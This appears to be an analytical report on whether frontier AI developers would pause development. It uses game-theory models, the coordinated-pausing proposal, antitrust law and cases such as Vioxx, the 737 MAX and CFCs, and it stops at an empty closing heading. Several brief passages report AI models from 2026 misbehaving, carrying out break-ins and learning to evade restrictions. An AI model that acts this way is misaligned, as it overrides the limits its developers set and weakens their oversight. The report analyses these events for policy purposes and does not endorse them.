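Suppose the hypothetical company, which would lose $300 billion in a severe accident and $6 billion from a pause, has one rival of the same size. Each company's work adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would ruin both. Each point adds $3 billion to each company's expected loss, so each expects to lose $6 billion if both continue. If both pause, each loses only $1 billion from the delay, because neither takes customers from the other.

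A company that pauses alone loses $6 billion from the pause and still bears $3 billion of risk from its rival. The rival bears the same risk but gains $4 billion from customers who switch, so its net gain is $1 billion. The table gives A's result first, then B's, in billions of dollars.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | −1, −1 | −9, +1 |
| A continues | +1, −9 | −6, −6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Company A does better by continuing whether B pauses (+$1 billion instead of −$1 billion) or continues (−$6 billion instead of −$9 billion). The same is true for B, so both continue and each loses $6 billion, although each would have lost only $1 billion if both had paused. A promise from B to pause wouldn't help, because A would continue even if it believed the promise.

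Now suppose the company that continues alone gains only $1 billion from its rival's customers, perhaps because most of them have long contracts. Its result falls from +1 to −2. A would then pause if it were sure that B would, since −1 is better than −2, but it would still continue if B continued. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and in it a believable promise to pause is enough to get the other company to pause too.

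B's choice matters less to A's decision as the danger grows. If each company's work added three points of risk, A would lose $15 billion by pausing alone and $18 billion by continuing alongside B, so it should pause whatever B does. The rule is the same as for a single company, except that *d* now covers only the risk that the company's own work adds. An executive who says that rivals make a pause pointless is therefore implying that his own company adds fairly little risk.

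Axios called the developers' position in July 2026 a classic prisoner's dilemma, but some of them describe an assurance game. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a June essay in which Anthropic expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so too. That statement may be sincere, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same thing without expecting to have to pause, if it thought at least one rival would refuse. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this objection, calling the June statement "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

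### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known mathematical model of an AI race is about cutting corners rather than pausing, but the incentives are similar. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

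A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

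*s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams choose complete safety. Five teams choose *s* = 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, these give the following chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
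|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, while reducing enmity between them lowers it. But adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking for winning. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

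The race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own capability or their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead, so it chooses a safety level *s* equal to its lead divided by *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, it chooses *s* = 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster to stay in front.

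There is reason for caution about OpenAI's promise to publish its models' perplexity regularly, because rivals would learn how close they are to each other. Without an agreement to slow down, a company that found a competitor just behind it might take less care. In the theoretical model behind this concern, however, teams can't observe each other's precautions or respond to them. An outside evaluator could confirm that a rival had paused, which is different information and the kind that companies in an assurance game need.

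### When cooperation is easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that help competing companies cooperate. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. One condition is trust. The other four correspond to results in the two-company example: both companies gain a lot if both cooperate, both lose a lot if neither does, a company that cooperates alone loses little, and a company that exploits the other's cooperation gains little.

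In the assurance version of the example, A should pause only if it thinks B is more than 75% likely to pause. If a lone pause cost $4 billion instead of $6 billion, the threshold would be 50%. Anything that lowers the cost of a lone pause, such as starting with a short one, therefore makes it easier for companies to risk going first.

Askell and colleagues suggest that companies collaborate on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight, create incentives to follow safety standards, and correct harmful misconceptions about AI development. One possible misconception is that being first is always valuable. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and the researchers accept that being first may bring little advantage. If so, companies have less reason to race. But speed seems to matter in this market, since most of Anthropic's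 revenue comes from models less than six months old.

They also point out that an AI race may have no finish line. That would help cooperation, because a company that broke an agreement would have to face the same rivals again. Suppose the two companies in the prisoner's dilemma chose every month whether to pause or continue. If A continued while B paused, A would get +1 instead of −1, a one-time gain of $2 billion. If B then resumed for good, A would get −6 instead of −1, a loss of $5 billion in every later month. Breaking the agreement would pay only if B failed to notice for a long time, or if A expected to win the race before B could respond.

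Real companies are rarely equally advanced. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models of the developers that spend the most on computing power, then spread as training gets cheaper. In their example, training an image classifier to a certain accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A developer with a clear lead can therefore remove nearly all of a new danger by pausing alone, but only until another developer catches up. Among the leading American companies, that would take a few months at most. A lone pause is useful if safeguards will be ready by then; otherwise it mainly changes which company develops the dangerous capability first.

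### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way for developers to stop together in *Coordinated Pausing*. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
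3. Other developers learn of the failure and also stop developing and deploying similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume once they reach certain safety thresholds.

In Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023), Schuett compared coordinated pausing with the best-known call for a pause, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023. The letter asked all developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Under coordinated pausing, companies would stop only after a failed test and for as long as the problem required, possibly many times, which would require less of them when there is no evidence of danger.

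Schuett thought the main obstacle was a lack of reliable tests, and the events of 2026 support him. OpenAI learned of its long-running model's misbehaviour only after it had started using the model, and Anthropic's audits had not led it to expect problems as severe as the break-ins. Under the scheme Alaga and Schuett describe, neither discovery would necessarily have counted as a failed test. Developers would also have to agree on which models are similar. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in September, for example, Anthropic and Google would have had an interest in arguing that their own models were different.

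The other obstacle that Schuett named is antitrust law, which affects each of the scheme's four versions differently.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause when one of their models fails | High |
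| Mutual auditor | Each developer separately hires the same auditor and promises to pause when any developer's model fails | Lower than for a contract, but still real |
| Legal requirement | The law makes developers pause | None |

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". American courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they generally condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them. A contract to stop developing and releasing products looks much like such an agreement. Felstead thinks that OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safer project and help it instead could have caused the same problem, since the two companies would have had to agree on the details.

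Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding argued before the Supreme Court that competition on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. A judge might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevented a catastrophe, because most of the victims would never have bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers would have to warn it about years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

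The law therefore discourages the features that would make a pause work. In a prisoner's dilemma, companies need a firm commitment, checks and a penalty for cheating, and all three would help a prosecutor prove an agreement existed. Felstead wants the government to publish guidance on which safety agreements are legal, and thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring pauses. He doesn't want a general exemption, because companies could use it to cover ordinary collusion.

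The US government came closest to the third step when it limited the release of GPT-5.6. According to Fortune (2026), it did so because the model's capabilities resembled those that had led it to restrict Anthropic's models. A danger found in one company's model led to limits on a rival's, without the companies having to agree. But the limits covered only release, so both companies could continue training.

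### Two moratoria in biology

Competing scientists have twice stopped a line of research together without a law requiring it. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about creating bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer viruses. The pause lasted about seven months, until some 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Those at the meeting agreed that most of the work could resume with containment that matched the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules for the researchers it funded.

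No breach of the moratorium is known, but scientists did not always follow the later rules. In 1977, when several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. By then, companies hoped to make insulin this way, so being first was worth more than it had been in 1974.

The other moratorium concerned H5N1 bird flu. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 they and other flu researchers, 39 in all, announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They extended it until January 2013, when they ended it for countries that had decided on safety rules. Researchers in the United States, or with American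 funding, waited until the US government published its own rules the following month. Again, no signatory is known to have broken the pause.

Both moratoria covered a short list of experiments, so laboratories could continue most of their work. Scientists benefit from a discovery mainly by publishing it, so anyone who cheated in secret would have gained little, and anyone who published the results would have exposed the cheating and put their grants at risk. As applied to the two-company example, continuing alone brought almost no advantage. The flu teams had also finished their most important experiments before they stopped, so they gave up less by pausing.

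AI developers share some of the biologists' advantages. Only a few companies can train frontier models, and their leaders know each other. But they can earn billions from a model without publishing how they made it, and they don't depend on a common funder who could punish them. A short list of forbidden experiments is also harder to write for AI, because the same training run can improve both a model's medical knowledge and its ability to hack. The biologists also knew what would end each pause. Without a similar condition, AI companies could reasonably fear that a joint pause would drag on, and each would have more reason to leave early.

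### Who slowed down in 2026?

OpenAI's leaders were discussing a joint pause before Amodei published his September essay. Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. On 12 September Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He also wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible.

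Rivals responded warmly. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Musk also supported the idea, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Musk's support is weak evidence that he would stop, because he signed the open letter of March 2023 and then announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had said at Davos in January 2026 that he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined, much the same condition as Anthropic's.

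OpenAI then paused alone in late September and did not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports, and says the last of them leads a ranking of coding agents. Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei most wants to slow. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, publicly worried about handing society over to AI. But there is no public sign that either company slowed down because OpenAI or Anthropic had.

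Release dates are an imperfect test, because Google must have trained those models before OpenAI paused. Delayed training would be better evidence. Anthropic did delay pretraining, and it told investors so about a month after OpenAI's September pause. Anthropic says it acted to meet its own higher standard, and nothing it has published connects the two decisions, although the timing would fit a response to OpenAI and a company falls less far behind if it slows down when a close rival has just done so.

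The clearest case of one company following another involves outside evaluators. In September, Anthropic committed to using them, Altman promised to match this, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. This is the "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for, in which careful companies set an example and others copy it. It worked here for a measure that puts little burden on companies and doesn't require anyone to stop. Anthropic's summer pause in testing also followed a disclosure by OpenAI, but the pause concerned break-ins by Anthropic's own models, so the company would have had reason to stop even if OpenAI had carried on.

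On 30 November, OpenAI argued that a developer that slows down alone can't know whether others are doing the same. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the company said its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to build it, and hopes every frontier developer will make the same commitment.

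OpenAI is right that companies need to know what their rivals are doing, but its proposal for shared capability limits leaves open who would enforce them. Without an enforcer, the limits might hold in an assurance game if the companies already trusted each other, but they would fail in a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement between competitors to limit their products' capabilities could also violate antitrust law, depending on its terms.

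Amodei wants a law instead, which would avoid the antitrust problem and bind companies that refuse to cooperate. UA.News reports that he considers a cap on the computing power companies use to make models more capable, as an alternative to capability thresholds. He prefers thresholds, which target dangerous models more precisely. A cap might be easier to check, since inspectors can measure computing power more reliably than a model's abilities, but they would still have to decide which work counts as improving capabilities.

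Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that rules written with the leading companies would help those companies keep out competitors. He also objects that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who would enforce the rules. These are reasonable worries about how to write the law, but they don't remove the problem it is meant to address, because smaller competitors would also add to the race.

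### Washington and Beijing

The US government could make a voluntary slowdown binding, but in 2026 it showed little interest. Axios reports that Altman said in July he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down, and that OpenAI had helped write the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. President Trump was sceptical when Amodei called for a slower pace in September. One reason for this reluctance is the fear that China would take the lead if American companies stopped.

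The fear of losing the lead to China is a better argument against a long pause than a short one. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, the upper range Amodei gives for the American lead over Chinese models is 6 to 12 months. If that is right, a joint two-month pause by American companies would leave most of the lead intact and barely change the companies' positions relative to each other. A year-long pause would probably use up the whole lead. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei wants to keep the export controls on advanced chips, partly for that purpose. But trying to slow China down may make its leaders less likely to trust an American offer to slow down together.

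China's government has not publicly offered to slow its own developers. The *Global Times*, which attacked Amodei's proposal, is state-run, but its articles are not official policy. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, and they could not recall those weights under an agreement to stop.

The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed it. The channel could help if one country's AI agents attacked the other's computers and both sides needed to establish quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. A joint pause would require much more, because each government would have to let the other check what its companies were training.

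## What made companies in other industries stop?

Medicine has the clearest rules for stopping. Before a large clinical trial begins, its organisers usually decide who will look at the results along the way, how often, and what would justify ending the trial early. Companies that already sell a product rarely have such rules. Merck and DuPont both played down early warnings. Merck then took four and a half years to withdraw its painkiller Vioxx, and DuPont took almost 14 to decide to give up CFCs. Boeing did not ground its 737 MAX after the first crash. Regulators grounded it less than five months later, after a second crash.

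### Stopping rules in clinical trials

In a typical trial, some patients get a new drug and the rest get a placebo (a dummy pill) or an existing treatment. Neither the patients nor their doctors know who gets which. An independent data monitoring board of doctors and statisticians compares the results at intervals. It can recommend ending the trial because the drug clearly works, because the trial is unlikely to show that it works (called futility), or because the drug is doing harm.

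The board has to allow for chance. Statisticians divide the difference between the groups by its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, and call the result Z. If the drug does nothing, Z falls outside the range −1.96 to 1.96 in only 5% of trials, so researchers who look at the data once usually treat such a result as evidence of an effect. But a board that looked five times with the same limit would wrongly see an effect in about 14% of trials of a useless drug, because each look is another chance to be misled. Companies that test changes to a website have the same problem. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports error rates above 8% with two looks and 11% with four.

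In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a limit that starts very high and falls with each look. For *K* equally spaced looks, the limit at look *k* is:

Z(*k*) = *c* × √(*K*/*k*)

Statisticians choose *c* so that the total chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. For five looks, *c* is about 2.04, so the limit at the first look is 2.04 × √5 = 4.56. The Z values below come from University of Athens course notes. The p-value is the chance of a result at least that extreme if the drug does nothing.

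| Look | Share of the data | Z needed to stop | p-value | Apparent effect needed, compared with the last look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 5 times |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.001 | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.008 | 1.7 times |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 | 1.25 times |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 | 1 |

At the first look, the drug must seem five times as effective as it would need to at the end. Early results come from few patients, so a few lucky recoveries can make a drug look very good. A trial that stops at that point will exaggerate the benefit and may miss side effects that take years to appear. The extra looks require only about 3% more patients than a single look would.

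Other rules divide the risk of error differently. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* compares O'Brien and Fleming's limits with Pocock's, which require a p-value below about 0.016 at every analysis. Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop early but harder to show at the end that the drug works.

These limits apply to stopping a trial because the drug works. Boards often stop for harm on weaker evidence, because continuing by mistake may kill patients. AI developers can apply the same distinction. O'Brien and Fleming's rule is a good reason not to declare a model safe after one encouraging early test, but it doesn't justify waiting for overwhelming proof of danger before pausing.

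### Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause ulcers and bleeding, and Merck hoped to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) describes Merck's VIGOR trial of 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems as those on naproxen, but 0.4% of them had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

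Merck had known the results of VIGOR since March 2000. It argued that Vioxx patients had more heart attacks than naproxen patients because naproxen protected the heart, not because Vioxx harmed it. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out. However, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks to explain the difference, and later studies of people who took it suggest a reduction of about 14%. In 2005, the journal's editors disclosed that the published article had left out three heart attacks among the Vioxx patients.

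The trials available by the end of 2000 included 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients. Together, they suggest that Vioxx more than doubled the risk, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. The comparisons with placebo included too few heart attacks to show whether naproxen explained the difference.

A placebo-controlled trial designed to study heart attacks could have settled whether Merck's drug increased the risk of them. According to *Failing the Public Health*, a critical commentary, Merck responded to unfavourable studies of patient records by insisting that only randomised trials could show whether there was a risk. Yet Merck did not start a suitable trial, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not ask for one. Meanwhile, Merck was spending more than $100 million a year advertising the drug to consumers. In April 2002, at the FDA's request, it added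 information about the risk to the drug's label.

The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial of whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel, which would have given Merck another use for the drug. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler et al., 2005) reports the results for 1,287 patients on Vioxx and 1,299 on a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and other problems related to blood clots affected 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years (relative risk 1.92, 95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). At those rates, if 1,000 similar patients took Vioxx for a year, about seven more of them would have such a problem.

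The APPROVe trial had no formal stopping rule, but it had an external safety board. The board told Merck of the results on 23 September 2004, and Merck withdrew Vioxx a week later, four and a half years after learning of VIGOR's results. The FDA had not ordered the withdrawal. KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns* quotes Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, as saying the company could probably have kept selling the drug with a new label. He said it chose not to because of "the availability of alternative therapies and the questions raised by the data". Vioxx had brought in $2.5 billion the year before.

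APPROVe was smaller than VIGOR, but it compared Vioxx with a placebo, so Merck's explanation could not account for the result. People outside the company had also seen the results, so Merck would have had to defend any decision to keep selling the drug. Patients could take other painkillers, which made withdrawal easier to justify, but these had been available all along and so can't explain its timing. The delay exposed more patients to harm. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

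### The 737 MAX

Regulators, not Boeing, grounded the 737 MAX. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pointing up too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, false readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, which crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Within ten days, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines how pilots should respond to such a fault, and Boeing started work on new software. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, a full fleet of 4,800 planes might have about 15 more fatal crashes over roughly 45 years. Fewer than 400 were flying at the time, so the risk over the next few months looked small, and the FAA let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157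 people.

One MAX crash could have been bad luck, but a second made that very unlikely. As a rough calculation, suppose ordinary airliners have one fatal crash in five million flights, and the MAX had made half a million flights. If the MAX were as safe as an ordinary airliner, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one crash, but only about a 0.5% chance of two or more. The FAA didn't have to rely on the crash count, though, because after the first crash it knew how MCAS could fail.

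China grounded the MAX on 11 March, and the European Union and many other countries followed the next day. Meanwhile, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured President Trump by phone that the plane was safe. Most of the world had grounded the plane by the time the FAA did so on 13 March, citing evidence from the crash site and satellite data that linked the two accidents. Boeing said the same day that it supported the FAA's decision.

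Boeing kept building the MAX for another nine months because it expected regulators to approve the plane again soon. By December it had about 400 finished planes in storage, and the FAA had made clear that approval would not come that year. Boeing was paying to build planes it could not deliver, so it suspended production from January 2020. No regulator had ordered this, and no new danger had come to light. Boeing slowly restarted production in May, six months before American regulators let the MAX fly again.

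The FAA lifted its grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. It required new pilot training and changes to MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, which now had to compare two sensors and could act only once each time they detected a steep angle. European regulators approved the plane in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

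The FAA acted faster after the next serious failure. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, and nobody died. The agency grounded 171 planes of that type the next day. Damage to the plane's reputation and the agency's own may have made it less willing to wait for a second accident. Inspecting one panel was also much easier than redesigning flight software.

### DuPont and CFCs

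DuPont, the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), took much longer to stop making them. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. A DuPont vice president told Congress that this was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor (1990).

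DuPont promised in a June 1975 newspaper advertisement that it was prepared to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed they were a health hazard. *Du Pont*, a critical case study, compares this promise with a trade magazine report from the following month, in which DuPont's chairman called the ozone theory "a science fiction tale". The promise had the same weakness as many AI safety frameworks, because the company that would lose money by stopping also judged the evidence.

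Customers reacted sooner. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the consumer goods company Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Others followed, and American regulators then phased out most CFC sprays. But the scientific case seemed to weaken in the early 1980s, when new reports predicted ozone losses of 2–4% instead of 10–15%. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. It had found several, but they were either too toxic or too expensive to compete while CFCs remained legal.

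In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year, two DuPont scientists calculated that the expected growth in CFC production would seriously damage the ozone layer in almost every scenario they tested. In September 1986, DuPont publicly supported a worldwide limit on emissions, although it still saw no immediate danger. The company said substitutes could be available in large quantities within about five years if there were incentives to develop them. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve CFC production by the end of the century.

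Three senators reminded DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, of the promise, and in early March 1988 he replied that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. An international scientific panel then reported that ozone had fallen by up to 3% over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. It gave no final date, but hoped to have substitutes for refrigeration within five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988).

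Heckert later said DuPont had acted on the science. Maxwell and Briscoe think profit mattered too. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and only a few large companies could make them. Customers would pay that price only if they could no longer buy CFCs, so DuPont could gain from a ban that also covered its rivals.

The dates suggest that both explanations are partly right. DuPont backed limits in 1986, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the ozone hole, so science alone doesn't explain that decision. The panel's findings do explain why the company changed its position within three weeks in 1988. By then it was developing substitutes, and a treaty would create a market for them. INSEAD's teaching case *DuPont's Choice* (2026) asks why DuPont had not brought science, innovation and work with governments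 together in the early 1970s. One answer is that without a ban, even a good substitute would have lost to cheaper CFCs.

DuPont did not get everything it expected. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for its substitutes, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Some substitutes also damaged ozone, though less than CFCs did, and others were strong greenhouse gases. DuPont also took years to stop. It planned to end most production in 1994, but the US Environmental Protection Agency asked it to continue through 1995 so that drivers could refill their car air conditioners.

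### How quickly companies recall products

Researchers have looked for patterns across hundreds of recalls. Hora, Bapuji and Roth (2011), in *Safety hazard and time to recall*, examined 528 American toy recalls by 216 companies between 1993 and 2008. They measured the time from a toy's first sale to its recall. The summary in strategy+business' *Shortening the Time Line for a Recall* gives three main results:

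- Preventive recalls, before any reported injury or damage, took about 750 days, or 150 days longer than recalls that followed such reports.
- Recalls for design flaws took about 130 days longer than recalls for manufacturing faults.
- Toy companies took much longer than retailers or distributors.

Hora and colleagues suggest that companies may delay preventive recalls to protect their share price, and investors do seem to react badly to early recalls. But the measure includes the time before anyone knew about the defect. A company may need years of inspections to find a defect that has hurt nobody, while an injury draws attention to one. The 150-day difference could therefore reflect slow discovery as well as reluctance to recall.

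Design flaws are harder for a company to admit than manufacturing faults because it can't blame a supplier. In AI, a badly configured test is more like a manufacturing fault, and a model that has learned to evade restrictions is more like a design flaw. After the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic kept its riskier training paused for longer than the tests run by its own staff, which it had also paused.

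Wowak, Ball and colleagues (2021) measured delay better in *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*, counting from when a company first learned of a defect. They studied 4,271 recalls of medical products by 92 listed companies from 2002 to 2013. For the most dangerous defects, an increase of one standard deviation in the share of women on a board was associated with a recall 16 days sooner, according to a summary by Harvard Kennedy School. The same increase was associated with 30% more recalls for minor defects, which are easier to leave uncorrected.

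University of Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows* reports that boards with women announced the most serious recalls 28 days sooner than all-male boards, a 35% reduction. This implies companies with all-male boards took about 80 days (28 / 0.35). The researchers compared each company with itself over time, so permanent differences between companies can't explain the result. But a company that appointed more women may have been improving its safety procedures anyway.

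Executive pay may also affect safety. Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak found in 2015 that companies whose chief executives received more stock options tended to have more recalls. Options gain value when the share price rises, but their holder loses nothing extra if it collapses, so they may encourage risk-taking. The study concerned how often products failed, not how quickly companies withdrew them.

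A company can also delay a recall by not investigating. *Before It's Too Late*, a study of recall delays using car industry data, treats how hard a manufacturer investigates a defect as a separate decision from when to recall. Merck did not run the trial that could have answered the question VIGOR raised, so for four years it had no conclusive result that would have forced it to act.

### Products that stayed on the market

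Well-known cases of companies withdrawing a product are a biased sample, because people rarely write case studies about companies that heard a similar warning and kept selling. Suppose that ten of 100 dangerous products were withdrawn, all after independent researchers had found strong evidence of harm. Whether the evidence mattered depends on how many of the other 90 had equally strong evidence against them. If all 90 did, the evidence can't explain why only those ten were withdrawn. If only 40 did, then 20% of the products with strong evidence against them were withdrawn, compared with none of the others.

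Leaded petrol is a counterexample because companies suspended sales early and then resumed them. General Motors' researchers discovered in 1921 that a lead compound made engines run more smoothly, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. The next year, five workers died of lead poisoning after an accident at a New Jersey plant that made the additive. Ethyl, the company that sold it, suspended sales in May 1925 while a government committee investigated.

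The committee compared 252 men, some of whom worked around leaded petrol, and found no clear harm in the short time available. It saw no good grounds for a ban but wanted research to continue, and Ethyl resumed sales in 1926. For the next four decades, scientists paid by the industry did most of that research. According to Multinational Monitor, General Motors' research director assured the president of the American Medical Association that even long exposure to exhaust fumes could not cause lead poisoning.

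The United States did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it. A major reason for the American phase-out was that lead ruined catalytic converters, which carmakers began fitting in the 1970s to meet limits on other pollutants. Studies linking low levels of lead to lower intelligence in children then strengthened the case.

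| Case | First major warning | Stop | Delay | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | VIGOR results, March 2000 | Withdrawal, September 2004 | 4.5 years | A placebo-controlled trial with an outside safety board |
| 737 MAX | First crash, October 2018 | Groundings, March 2019 | 4.5 months | A second crash, and regulators who could act |
| CFCs | Ozone theory, 1974 | DuPont's decision, March 1988 | Almost 14 years | Measured ozone loss, substitutes and a treaty |
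| Leaded petrol in the US | Workers' deaths, 1924 | Ban for road vehicles, 1996 | 72 years | Catalytic converters, and later evidence of harm |

The comparison suggests that substitutes are less decisive than they seem in DuPont's case. General Motors researchers knew in the 1920s that alcohol could also make engines run more smoothly, but the company could not control alcohol as it could a patented additive. A substitute seems to help most when the company can profit from it or the law forbids the original. The comparison also suggests that it matters who collects the evidence. Vioxx stayed on the market for years after the first warning, but independent scientists were able to study it, as few had been able to study lead before the 1960s.

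Companies sometimes withdraw products that aren't dangerous, though famous cases can give the opposite impression. In 1983 the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, stopped selling it because lawsuits had made it too expensive to sell. Hundreds of families had claimed that the drug caused birth defects, but large studies found no such effect, and the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. Pregnant women in the United States went without an approved treatment for morning sickness for those 30 years.

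### How AI differs

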